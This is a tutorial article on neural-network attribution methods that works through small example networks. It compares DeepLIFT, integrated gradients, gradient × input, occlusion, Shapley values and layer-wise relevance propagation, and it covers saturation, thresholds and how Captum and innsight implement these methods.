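# DeepLIFT and integrated gradients: two ways to attribute a neural network's output to its inputs

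## Attribution scores and the gradient

DeepLIFT and integrated gradients explain an output of a neural network in terms of its input. Both give each input feature (a pixel, a word, a letter of a DNA sequence) a number called its attribution or contribution score. A positive score means that the feature pushed the output up, and a negative score means that it pushed the output down. For a network that labels a photograph "boat", the pixel scores form a heatmap that shows whether the high scores lie on the boat or on the water around it. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) gives the practical reason for checking this, which is that a network can reach high accuracy by exploiting artifacts in its data. That matters a good deal in medicine or in a self-driving car.

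Both methods compare the actual input with a reference input that represents a neutral or empty case. DeepLIFT measures how much each neuron's activation differs between the two inputs, and traces the difference in the output back to the input features in a single backward pass. Integrated gradients averages the network's gradient along the straight line from the reference to the actual input, then multiplies each feature's average by the change in that feature.

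*Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) described an early version of DeepLIFT in May 2016, and *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016), from a group at Google, introduced integrated gradients that November. The papers that people now cite for the two methods both came out in August 2017, at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Sydney. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) revised DeepLIFT and added a new rule. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justified integrated gradients by a list of properties that an attribution method ought to have. Each group objected to the other's work in print. Nine years later, both methods are still standard points of comparison, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong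 and Commey, 2026), a survey of the field, covers both.

Sarpong and Commey also warn that an attribution describes how a model arrives at its output, not whether intervening on the feature would change anything in the world. The scores bear on that causal question only under assumptions about the data that researchers seldom state.

### Units, the forward pass and the backward pass

A neural network is a large formula whose building block is the unit. A unit takes the numbers xᵢ from the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight wᵢ, and adds up the products together with a constant b, the bias:

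z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Each unit then applies a fixed nonlinear function f to its weighted sum z and passes f(z) to the next layer. The rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Without nonlinearities, the whole network would reduce to one weighted sum, and there would be little disagreement about how to attribute its output to its inputs.

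The forward pass is the calculation from the input through all the layers to the output. In a classifier, the last weighted sum for a class is called its logit, which can be any real number. The classifier then turns logits into probabilities with a sigmoid, or with a softmax when there are many classes.

A network small enough to work through by hand has two inputs, two ReLU units and an output y that plays the part of a logit:

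h₁ = ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ − 1)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y = 2h₁ − h₂

The actual input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, and the reference is zero for both features. The table gives the forward pass for these two inputs and for the two mixtures that take one feature from each.

| x₁ | x₂ | Weighted sum in h₁ | h₁ | h₂ | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
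| 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the derivative ∂y/∂xᵢ, the rate at which y changes when xᵢ changes slightly and the other features are held fixed. The backward pass computes this rate for all the features at once by applying the chain rule from the output back to the inputs. At a weighted sum it multiplies by the weight, and at a nonlinearity it multiplies by the slope of the curve at the current z. If several paths lead from a feature to the output, the gradient is the sum of the products along each path. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) write the gradient in this form in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

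At the input (2, 1), both ReLUs have positive weighted sums, so both have slope 1. The route from x₁ through h₁ gives 3 × 1 × 2 = 6, and the route through h₂ gives 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1, so the gradient for x₁ is 5. The routes from x₂ give −4 and −1, so its gradient is −5. The amount of computation hardly depends on the number of features, because one forward and one backward pass are enough even for an image with a million pixels.

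### The local and the global question

Since the gradient is already one number per feature, it might seem to be an attribution as it stands. Ancona and colleagues use a small investment example to show what would go wrong. A linear model predicts an investor's capital in ten years, C, from two investments:

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradient is 1.05 for x₁ and 10 for x₂, whatever the amounts. An investor with one more dollar to place should therefore put it into x₂, where it returns almost ten times as much. Now suppose that she has put 100,000 dollars into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂. Her capital comes to 115,000 dollars, of which x₁ contributes 105,000 and x₂ contributes 10,000. The order of the two investments has reversed. (Ancona and colleagues print the contribution of x₂ as 1,000, a slip, since their own total of 115,000 requires 10,000.)

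An input's gradient and its attribution score can differ without contradiction because they measure different things. The gradient measures how the output would respond to a small change in the input, while DeepLIFT and integrated gradients measure how much the input contributed to the output. Montavon and colleagues make the same distinction for a network that detects cars. A gradient shows what would make an image more or less a car, but someone who wants an explanation usually wants to know what makes it a car. Gradients are well suited to finding the smallest change that shifts the output, for instance to build an adversarial example, an image altered slightly to make a classifier fail.

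Ancona and colleagues call the question about small changes local and the question about contributions global. Most other authors call a method local if it explains one decision and global if it explains the model as a whole, as does *Robust Explainability* (2021), a tutorial on gradient-based attribution. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients are global in Ancona and colleagues' sense but local in the usual sense, which is why the title of Sarpong and Commey's survey includes the word "local".

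The simplest way to turn the gradient into a contribution is to multiply it by the input. This method, gradient × input, gives feature i the score xᵢ · ∂y/∂xᵢ. Sundararajan and colleagues call it a reasonable starting point because people who debug linear models routinely look at each coefficient times its feature value, and the gradient is the natural counterpart of the coefficients in a deep network. A feature scores high when it is present in the input and the network is sensitive to it. The score is exact for a linear model, but for a deep network it has the same weaknesses as the gradient, which is zero wherever the output is flat around the actual input.

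### The reference and the output change

A contribution is always measured against a reference input, often called the baseline. The figure of 105,000 dollars for x₁ assumes a comparison with an investor who put in nothing. Compared with someone who had put 90,000 into x₁ and 1,000 into x₂, x₁ would account for 10,500 dollars of the difference and x₂ for none of it. Sundararajan and colleagues justify using a baseline by the way people assign blame to a cause, which is to imagine the outcome without it. For image networks, they treat a black image as the natural way to represent absence, though the user chooses the baseline and the choice depends on the task.

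Shrikumar and colleagues write the difference-from-reference of any quantity t in the network as Δt = t − t⁰, where t⁰ is the value of t when the network runs on the reference input. In the small network, Δy = 3 − 0 = 3. Inside h₁, the weighted sum rises by 4, from −1 to 3, but the unit's output rises only by 3, from 0 to 3, because the ReLU sets negative values to zero.

Both methods require the scores of all the features to add up to the output's difference-from-reference:

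C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ = Δy

In the DeepLIFT papers this requirement is called summation-to-delta, and Sundararajan and colleagues call it completeness. It puts the scores in the same units as the output and makes them account for the whole change. Sundararajan and colleagues find it most valuable when the size of the output matters and not just the top label, as in a model that estimates insurance premiums from a customer's credit record. The requirement is still fairly weak because it fixes only the total, so two methods can both satisfy it and give every feature a different score.

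Gradient × input fails this test in the small network. Its scores are 2 × 5 = 10 for x₁ and 1 × (−5) = −5 for x₂, a total of 5, although the output rose by only 3. The difference comes from the bias of −1 in h₁, which is multiplied by a weight of 2 and so lowers the output by 2. Without the bias, y would be 2 × 4 − 3 = 5, which matches the total of the scores. According to Montavon and colleagues, gradient × input adds up exactly to the output in any ReLU network without biases. In other networks, it is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting the input to zero, as Shrikumar and colleagues described it in 2016. The estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the input falls to zero. In the small network it does not, because h₁ switches off before the input reaches zero.

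Because of summation-to-delta, the scores also depend on which output one explains. Shrikumar and colleagues take a sigmoid output whose logit is x₁ + x₂, with a reference of zero for both features, which gives a reference output of 0.5. At x₁ = 50 and x₂ = 0, the output is almost exactly 1, and the score of x₁ is the entire change of 0.5. At x₁ = x₂ = 100, the output is again almost 1, but each feature now has a score of 0.25. The score of x₁ has halved even though its contribution to the logit has doubled. Shrikumar and colleagues therefore compute DeepLIFT scores on the logit. Sundararajan and colleagues define integrated gradients for a function with values between 0 and 1, such as a class probability, but their proof of completeness also holds for logits.

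### Occlusion and the Shapley value

Another method, occlusion, measures contributions without derivatives by removing a feature, running the network again and seeing how much the output changes. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus slid a grey patch across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. In genomics, researchers similarly simulate mutations at single positions of a DNA sequence. Ancona and colleagues use the simplest version, which sets one feature at a time to zero.

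Occlusion is attractive because it measures a real change in the output. But it is slow, since every feature or patch needs its own forward pass, and Ancona and colleagues report that elaborate versions can take hours for a single image. The result also depends on how much of the input one removes at a time. In their test on a photograph, the heatmap concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large.

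The reason is that features interact, as the small network shows. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 3 to −1, so its occlusion score is 4. Removing x₂ raises the output from 3 to 8, so its score is −5. The two scores add up to −1, but the actual change is 3. The effect of x₂ depends on x₁. When x₁ is 2, raising x₂ from 0 to 1 lowers the output by 5, but when x₁ is 0, it lowers the output by only 1. Occlusion removes each feature while the others keep their actual values, so it measures only the larger of these two effects.

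The Shapley value averages over both situations. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among the players. For attribution, one starts at the reference, switches the features to their actual values one after another, and credits each feature with the change in the output at the moment of its switch. The credit depends on the order, and the Shapley value of a feature is its average credit over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders. If r₁ and r₂ are the reference values and F is the function that the network computes, the Shapley value of x₁ is

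φ₁ = ½ [F(x₁, r₂) − F(r₁, r₂)] + ½ [F(x₁, x₂) − F(r₁, x₂)]

and the formula for x₂ is the same with the roles exchanged. The table above supplies the numbers for the small network: φ₁ = ½ (8 − 0) + ½ (3 + 1) = 6, and φ₂ = ½ (−1 − 0) + ½ (3 − 8) = −3. They add up to 3, as they must, because every order begins at the reference and ends at the actual input.

This definition gives an absent feature its reference value. Sarpong and Commey describe two other conventions, which average the output over many possible values of the absent features. One draws those values without regard to the features that are present, and the other draws only values that plausibly occur alongside them. When features are correlated, the two conventions generally give different Shapley values, so the Shapley values depend on how absence is defined.

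The larger obstacle is the amount of computation. With n features there are n! orders, and an image of 100 by 100 pixels has n = 10,000. Sampling a few orders at random reduces the computation, but each order still takes n runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues also suspect that the network's outputs on the intermediate inputs, which are part reference and part actual image, may be artifacts, because these inputs may look unlike anything in the training data. Shrikumar and colleagues present DeepLIFT as a fast approximation of the Shapley values, building on a connection that Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee had pointed out in 2016.

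## How DeepLIFT passes contributions backward

DeepLIFT computes the scores of all the features with two forward passes, one on the reference and one on the actual input, and a single backward pass. The backward pass works like the one for the gradient except at the nonlinearities, where it multiplies by a ratio of two finite changes instead of the slope of the curve. A small network with two ReLU units shows each step:

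z₁ = x₁ + x₂ − 1

z₂ = x₁ − x₂ + 1

t = 2·ReLU(z₁) − ReLU(z₂)

The reference is zero for both features, and the actual input is x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1. The symbols h₁ and h₂ stand for ReLU(z₁) and ReLU(z₂).

### The two forward passes

The user chooses reference values for the input features only. A forward pass on this reference gives the reference values of all the other units, and DeepLIFT stores them. It then runs the network on the actual input and subtracts the stored values. In the small network this gives:

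| Quantity | On the reference | On the actual input | Difference-from-reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| h₁ | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| z₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| h₂ | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| t | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The output rises from −1 to 2, so Δt = 3, and the scores of x₁ and x₂ must add up to 3. The bias in z₂ gives h₂ a reference value of 1 even though the reference input is all zeros.

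### Contributions and multipliers

Summation-to-delta applies inside the network as well as to the input features. Take a target unit t and a set of units x₁, …, xₙ whose values are enough to compute t, with none to spare. DeepLIFT requires that

C(x₁, t) + C(x₂, t) + … + C(xₙ, t) = Δt

where C(xᵢ, t) is the part of Δt that it attributes to Δxᵢ. In the small network the set can be {x₁, x₂}, {z₁, z₂} or {h₁, h₂}, and the contributions add up to 3 each time. The set {h₁, h₂, x₁} does not qualify. Since x₁ acts on t only through h₁ and h₂, the sum would count its effect twice.

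The multiplier from x to t is the contribution per unit of change in x:

m(x, t) = C(x, t) / Δx

If x has risen by 2 and contributes 6 to Δt, its multiplier is 3. A partial derivative is the same kind of ratio for an infinitesimal change in x. DeepLIFT uses two rules to find the multipliers between one layer and the next, one for weighted sums and one for nonlinearities.

### The Linear rule and the bias

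For a weighted sum y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the difference-from-reference is

Δy = w₁Δx₁ + w₂Δx₂ + …

The Linear rule gives each input its own term of this sum, so the contribution of xᵢ is wᵢΔxᵢ and its multiplier is the weight wᵢ. The full version of the rule has separate multipliers for positive and negative terms, but this matters only for the RevealCancel rule.

The bias b is missing from Δy because it is the same in both forward passes. On the reference, the unit computes y⁰ = w₁x₁⁰ + w₂x₂⁰ + … + b, and subtracting this from y removes b. DeepLIFT therefore never gives a score to a bias. A bias can still affect the features' scores, since it shifts the point at which a nonlinearity switches on. Without the −1 in z₁, the weighted sum would rise from 0 to 3, and h₁ would rise by 3 instead of 2.

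For some inputs, the division between weights and bias is arbitrary, which makes the scores arbitrary too. Networks that read DNA usually have four inputs for each position in the sequence, one each for A, C, G and T. The input for the letter present is 1, and the other three are 0. Suppose that for one position a unit has a weight of 6 for C and 5 for each of the other letters, with no bias. Weights of 1 for C and 0 for the others, with a bias of 5, would give the same activation for every sequence. But with a reference of all zeros, an A at that position contributes 5 to the first version and nothing to the second. In the 2016 version of DeepLIFT, Shrikumar and colleagues recommended subtracting the mean of the four weights from each of them and adding it to the bias before computing any scores. Both versions then have a weight of 0.75 for C and −0.25 for each of the other letters.

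### The Rescale rule

A nonlinearity such as a ReLU or a sigmoid has a single input, so y = f(x). Summation-to-delta then requires the contribution of x to be the whole of Δy, and the multiplier is

m(x, y) = Δy / Δx

This is the Rescale rule. In the small network, z₁ rises by 3 and h₁ by 2, so the multiplier from z₁ to h₁ is 2/3. Both z₂ and h₂ rise by 1, so their multiplier is 1.

On a graph of f, the multiplier is the slope of the straight line from the reference point to the actual point. It is also the average slope of the curve between them. As z₁ goes from −1 to 2, the ReLU has a slope of 0 for the first third and 1 for the rest, so its average slope is 2/3.

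The ratio is undefined when Δx is zero, and rounding errors can dominate it when Δx is tiny. As x approaches its reference value, the ratio approaches the derivative of f at that value, so Shrikumar and colleagues use the derivative whenever x is close to its reference.

Setting the multiplier to zero in such cases would erase the scores of features that cancel each other, although the sum would still be right because Δy is also zero. If the input to the small network is (1, 1), x₁ raises z₂ by 1 and x₂ lowers it by 1, so z₂ stays at its reference value of 1. The slope of the ReLU there is 1, so DeepLIFT gives x₁ a contribution of 1 to h₂ and x₂ a contribution of −1. At the neighbouring input (1.01, 1), the ratio is 0.01/0.01 = 1, and the contributions are 1.01 and −1. With a multiplier of zero, both contributions would drop to zero at (1, 1) but stay close to 1 and −1 on either side of it.

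### The chain rule for multipliers

The two rules give multipliers only between neighbouring layers. To get from an input feature to the output, DeepLIFT combines them with a chain rule. Let x₁, x₂, … be the units of one layer, y₁, y₂, … the units of the next layer, and t the target:

m(xᵢ, t) = Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t)

The multiplier from xᵢ to t is a sum over all units yⱼ between them. The chain rule for derivatives has the same form, so one backward pass is enough.

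If the contributions add up correctly from x to y and from y to t, the chain rule makes them add up from x to t. The contribution of xᵢ to t is Δxᵢ · m(xᵢ, t), so the total is

Σᵢ Δxᵢ Σⱼ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · m(yⱼ, t)

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) · [Σᵢ m(xᵢ, yⱼ) · Δxᵢ]

= Σⱼ m(yⱼ, t) · Δyⱼ

= Δt

The first step changes the order of the two sums. The bracketed sum is the total contribution of the x layer to yⱼ, which equals Δyⱼ by summation-to-delta. The last step applies summation-to-delta to the y layer and t. Repeating this argument one layer at a time extends the result back to the input features.

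The proof requires only that the contributions add up to each Δyⱼ, so it doesn't depend on the specific formulas of the Linear and Rescale rules. A rule that split every Δyⱼ equally among its inputs, whatever their weights, would also give the correct total as long as all those inputs had changed. A correct total therefore shows that the software works as intended, but it is no evidence that DeepLIFT has divided that total sensibly among the features.

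In 2016, Shrikumar and colleagues arrived at the chain rule from an assumption about inheritance. If x accounts for a certain fraction of Δy, it inherits that fraction of whatever y contributes to t:

C(x, t) = Σⱼ [C(x, yⱼ) / Δyⱼ] · C(yⱼ, t)

Replacing C(yⱼ, t) with m(yⱼ, t) · Δyⱼ cancels Δyⱼ, and dividing both sides by Δx gives the chain rule. DeepLIFT therefore passes multipliers backward and converts them into contributions only at the end. Passing contributions backward would require dividing by Δyⱼ at every unit, which is numerically unstable when Δyⱼ is small.

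### The backward pass in numbers

In the small network, the backward pass starts at t, which is a weighted sum of h₁ and h₂. By the Linear rule, their multipliers are the weights:

m(h₁, t) = 2 and m(h₂, t) = −1

The next step back goes through the two ReLUs, whose multipliers are 2/3 and 1:

m(z₁, t) = 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 and m(z₂, t) = 1 × (−1) = −1

Each feature reaches t through both z₁ and z₂. The weights of x₁ are 1 and 1, and those of x₂ are 1 and −1:

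m(x₁, t) = 1 × 4/3 + 1 × (−1) = 1/3

m(x₂, t) = 1 × 4/3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7/3

Finally, DeepLIFT multiplies each of these by the feature's own difference-from-reference:

C(x₁, t) = 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

C(x₂, t) = 1 × 7/3 = 7/3

The scores add up to 3, which is Δt.

Gradient × input gives different scores. Both ReLUs are active at (2, 1), so both have a slope of 1, and the gradient is 1 for x₁ and 3 for x₂. Multiplying by the feature values gives scores of 2 and 3, which total 5, whereas the output is 2 and its change is 3. As in the previous section's example, the total exceeds the change because h₁ switches off before the input reaches zero.

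The Shapley values of the two features are 1 and 2, so DeepLIFT ranks them in the same order but gives x₂ a larger share. The difference also arises in h₁, where the Rescale rule applies the same multiplier, 2/3, to the contributions of x₁ and x₂ to z₁. The rule does not account for how h₁ would have responded to one feature without the other.

### DeepLIFT as a modified gradient

Since the chain rule for multipliers has the same form as the chain rule for derivatives, and the multiplier of a weighted sum is its weight in both cases, DeepLIFT differs from an ordinary gradient calculation only at the nonlinearities. Ancona and colleagues made this precise. In their formula for the gradient as a sum over paths, they replaced the slope f′(z) at each nonlinearity by a general factor g(z):

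modified gradient = Σ over paths (product of the weights × product of the factors g)

With g(z) = f′(z), this is the ordinary gradient. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule uses

g(z) = [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰)

where z⁰ is the value of z on the reference, and then multiplies the result by xᵢ − xᵢ⁰. In the small network, the path from x₁ through h₁ contributes 1 × 2/3 × 2 = 4/3 and the path through h₂ contributes 1 × 1 × (−1) = −1. Their sum is 1/3, the multiplier found above.

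This formulation makes DeepLIFT easy to program. Every framework for training neural networks already includes backpropagation, the routine that computes gradients. A programmer can keep that routine and replace only the derivative of each nonlinearity. Ancona and colleagues demonstrated this in the TensorFlow framework with a function a few lines long.

Captum, a library of attribution methods for PyTorch, implements DeepLIFT by modifying backpropagation. It runs the network on the reference and the actual input in one batch and stores the values that enter and leave each nonlinearity. During backpropagation, it uses these values to compute Δoutput / Δinput for each nonlinearity and multiplies the incoming gradient by this ratio instead of by the derivative. Weighted sums need no special treatment, since their derivatives are already the right multipliers. Finally, it multiplies the result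 for each input feature by the feature's actual value minus its reference value.

According to Captum's *DeepLift* documentation, the reference is zero by default. Captum uses the ordinary derivative when Δinput is smaller than 10⁻¹⁰, a threshold that users can adjust to their model's numerical precision. It can also report the difference between the sum of the scores and the change in the output. This check is useful because any nonlinearity that Captum doesn't recognise keeps its ordinary derivative. If that happened to both ReLUs in the small network, the scores would be 2 and 3, and the check would show a discrepancy of 2.

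The way a model's code is written can easily cause such failures. Captum attaches its replacement derivatives to modules, the building blocks from which PyTorch programmers assemble a network. A programmer can also apply a ReLU or an exponential as a plain function, without creating a module, and the library now has separate code to catch the most common of these calls. Reusing one module in several places causes another problem, because the module can store only one pair of inputs and outputs. In that case, Captum stops and displays an instruction to use each module only once.

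The alternative is to rebuild the network, as the R package innsight does. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (Koenen and Wright, 2023) describes how the package converts a trained model into a copy whose layers each have the attribution rules built in. This takes more programming because each type of layer needs its own code, but innsight offers the RevealCancel rule, which Captum does not support.

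### Layer-wise relevance propagation

The formulation of Ancona and colleagues also relates DeepLIFT to an older method. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015, divides the output value itself among the features by passing it backward through the layers, with each unit sharing out what it receives in proportion to the weighted activations of its inputs. If unit j has received the relevance rⱼ, its input xᵢ gets

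[wⱼᵢxᵢ / zⱼ] · rⱼ

where zⱼ is the whole weighted sum of unit j, including its bias. The variant that Ancona and colleagues analyse, ε-LRP, adds a small number ε to the denominator so that it cannot come too close to zero.

LRP is defined without gradients, but Ancona and colleagues showed that ε-LRP is also a modified gradient when ε is negligible. Its factor is f(z)/z, the nonlinearity's output divided by its input. The table compares the three methods and gives their results for the small network.

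| Method | Factor at a nonlinearity | Factors in h₁ and h₂ | Final multiplication by | Scores of x₁ and x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | f′(z) | 1 and 1 | xᵢ | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | 1 and 1 | xᵢ | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | [f(z) − f(z⁰)] / (z − z⁰) | 2/3 and 1 | xᵢ − xᵢ⁰ | 2/3 and 7/3 | 3 |

LRP and gradient × input agree here because both units are ReLUs. The ratio f(z)/z equals the slope of f, which is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. The two methods therefore give the same scores in any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, as Shrikumar and colleagues proved in 2016. LRP was meant to divide up the output of 2, but the features receive 5. The remaining −3 goes to the biases, with −2 going to the one in z₁ and −1 to the one in z₂.

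DeepLIFT agrees with LRP under different conditions. Ancona and colleagues require a reference of zero, a network without biases, and nonlinearities that all pass through the origin, so that f(0) = 0. An input of zeros then produces zero at every unit, so z⁰ and f(z⁰) are both 0 and DeepLIFT's factor reduces to f(z)/z. The ReLU and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), an S-shaped curve between −1 and 1, both pass through the origin. With tanh units, however, neither method generally matches gradient × input.

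The small network meets all these conditions once its two biases are removed. The weighted sums at (2, 1) are then 3 and 1, and the output is 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. All three methods give scores of 2 and 3, which now add up to both the output and its change.

Koenen and Wright omit the condition on biases when they summarise this result. They write that DeepLIFT coincides with LRP and with gradient × input if the reference is zero and the nonlinearities pass through the origin. The small network with its biases meets both conditions, but DeepLIFT still gives different scores. Trained networks usually have biases, so the difference matters in practice.

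It is harder to tell how much non-zero biases matter. Shrikumar and colleagues argued in 2016 that these biases were the reason DeepLIFT gave better results than gradient × input. In one test, a network had to recognise DNA sequences that contained both of two short patterns, GATA and CAGATG. DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, whereas gradient × input missed GATA. But they illustrated this with plots of example sequences, and did not train a network without biases to see whether the difference would disappear.

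Nonlinearities that do not pass through the origin cause a more serious problem for LRP. The sigmoid has a value of 0.5 at zero, so its factor f(z)/z becomes very large when z is close to zero. At z = 0.01 the factor is about 50, although the sigmoid's slope there is only about 0.25. DeepLIFT subtracts the reference value before dividing, so with z⁰ = 0 its factor is also about 0.25. Ancona and colleagues tested LRP on networks that classify handwritten digits. With sigmoid or softplus units (softplus is a smooth version of the ReLU), LRP gave meaningless scores concentrated on a few pixels. They suspected that the large factors were the cause but did not test this separately.

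## Saturated and thresholded units

The slope of a nonlinearity at the actual input can differ greatly from its slope over most of the range between the reference and that input. It is too small to account for the rise if the curve rose early and then flattened, and too large if the curve was flat for a long way and has only just begun to rise. Shrikumar and colleagues use a tiny network for each case to show why DeepLIFT compares two points on the curve.

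### The flat network

The network for saturation has two inputs and one ReLU:

h = ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂)

y = 1 − h

The reference is zero for both inputs, which gives h = 1 and y = 0. As the inputs rise, h falls until it reaches 0 at i₁ + i₂ = 1, and y then stays at 1. At the actual input (1, 1), the weighted sum in h is −1, where the ReLU's slope is zero. The gradient of y is therefore zero for both inputs, and so is gradient × input, although the output has risen from 0 to 1.

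For DeepLIFT, the weighted sum falls by 2, from 1 to −1, and h falls by 1, from 1 to 0. The Rescale multiplier at the ReLU is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 1/2. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the multiplier from each input to y is (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2. Each input changes by 1 and gets a score of 0.5, and the two scores add up to the output change of 1. The Shapley values are also 0.5 each, because whichever input is switched first gets all the credit, and Shapley values average over both orders.

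In explaining this result, Shrikumar and colleagues write that the derivative of y with respect to h is zero. This is a slip, since y = 1 − h and that derivative is therefore −1 everywhere, the same as DeepLIFT's multiplier for this step. It is the derivative of h with respect to the inputs that is zero, as they state correctly earlier in the paper.

The example also shows that an inactive unit can matter, since y is 1 only because h is 0. Shrikumar and colleagues made this point in 2016 and extended it to sigmoid and tanh units, which have almost no slope at high or low inputs. Recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, use such units as gates that control what information is kept from one step to the next. A fully open or fully closed gate may be decisive, but its gradient is close to zero. In 2017 they still listed how to apply DeepLIFT to recurrent networks as an open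 question.

### What occlusion misses

Occlusion also fails on the flat network. Setting i₁ to 0 leaves i₂ = 1, which is enough to keep y at 1, and the reverse is also true, so both occlusion scores are zero. Only removing both inputs together lowers the output, but the computation needed to test combinations grows quickly. For example, a DNA sequence of 200 letters has 200 single positions but 19,900 pairs.

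The flat network works like a logical OR, in which either input is enough. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that removing one feature at a time gives features too little credit in such cases and too much when they work only in combination. The table compares the flat network with a plain average and with a network that needs both inputs. All three output 0 at (0, 0) and 1 at (1, 1). The two inputs have equal scores, so the table shows the score for only one.

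| Network | y at (1, 0) and (0, 1) | Gradient × input | Occlusion | DeepLIFT (Rescale) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − ReLU(1 − i₁ − i₂), either input suffices | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (i₁ + i₂)/2, plain average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ReLU(i₁ + i₂ − 1), both inputs needed | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The occlusion scores add up to 0, 1 and 2, although the output changes by 1 each time. The DeepLIFT scores always add up to 1, but they are the same for all three networks. Someone who saw only these scores could not tell whether removing one input would leave the output at 1, halve it or reduce it to 0. Ancona and colleagues explain that no method that gives each feature a single number can avoid this problem, because one number per feature is too little to describe how features interact.

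They also found signs of the problem in a network that classifies handwritten digits. They removed the pixels of a single image of a zero one by one, starting with the highest score. For about the first 20 pixels, the output changed faster when they followed the ranking from occlusion. After that, following the ranking from integrated gradients had the larger effect. They suggest that in a group of similar pixels, no single one matters much, but removing several of them lowers the output. They also removed random groups of features in several other networks. In all these experiments, the larger the group, the less well its summed occlusion scores predicted the effect of removing it.

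Redundancy has the same effect inside language models. Attention combines information from different positions in a text. It gives each position a score, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and takes a weighted average of the values at those positions. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a case in which two positions share the weight and have identical values. Removing the score of either position shifts the weight to the other, so the average stays the same. The gradient with respect to each score is also zero, because moving weight between equal values does not change the average.

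Researchers call this self-repair, a term that also covers later parts of a model compensating for a missing one. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), this compensation makes it unclear whether the missing part was irrelevant or important but backed up. The problem is limited because the compensation is usually incomplete and a few parts matter so much more than the rest that they stand out anyway. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) adds that removing a part can mislead researchers about what it did, as well as how much it mattered.

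This weakness also matters when researchers use removal to check another method. In 2016, Sundararajan and colleagues examined a photograph that GoogleNet, an image classifier, labelled "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out parts of these areas, the probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, and they concluded that the gradient had highlighted irrelevant pixels. They were probably right, but we would also expect an unchanged output if those areas had carried the same information as the camera. They suspect that the gradients of important features become small only after the network has learned those features well. If so, we should expect saturation in an accurate network.

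### The threshold network

The second toy network is a single ReLU with a bias of −10:

y = ReLU(x − 10)

The reference is x = 0, which gives y = 0. y stays at 0 until x passes 10 and then grows at the same rate as x.

| x | y | Gradient × input | DeepLIFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10.1 | 0.1 | 10.1 | 0.1 |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Gradient × input jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x crosses the threshold, because the slope changes from 0 to 1 and the method multiplies the slope by x. At x = 10.1, the score is about a hundred times the output. Above the threshold, the score always exceeds the output by 10, the amount the bias subtracts. At x = 10.1, DeepLIFT's multiplier is 0.1/10.1, or about 0.0099, so its score is 0.1. The DeepLIFT score rises continuously because y rises continuously from its reference value.

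Shrikumar and colleagues observed such a jump in a network trained on simulated DNA. They inserted short patterns to which the proteins GATA1 and TAL1 bind into random 200-letter sequences, and trained the network to recognise which patterns were present. For each possible match, they compared the importance score with the match's log-odds, which measures how much better the letters fit the pattern than the random background. With gradient × input, the importance rose suddenly at a log-odds of about 7 and changed little above that, so weak matches could score almost as high as strong ones. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients gave a more gradual rise. The evidence consists of scatter plots from artificial sequences. On handwritten digits, gradient × input did about as well as integrated gradients, which suggests that both failures are rare in that task.

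Gradient × input is still in use despite these problems. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) notes that researchers who study the inner workings of language models rediscovered it under the name attribution patching.

### The mean slope

DeepLIFT handles both toy networks because the Rescale multiplier equals the mean slope of the nonlinearity between the reference and the actual input. In the flat network, the ReLU has a slope of 1 for the first half of that interval and 0 for the second half. In the threshold network at x = 10.1, the slope is 0 for the first 10 units and 1 for the last 0.1.

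| Nonlinearity | z on the reference | z on the actual input | Slope at the actual input | Mean slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU in the flat network | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| ReLU in the threshold network | −10 | 0.1 | 1 | about 0.0099 |
| Sigmoid | 0 | 10 | about 0.00005 | about 0.05 |

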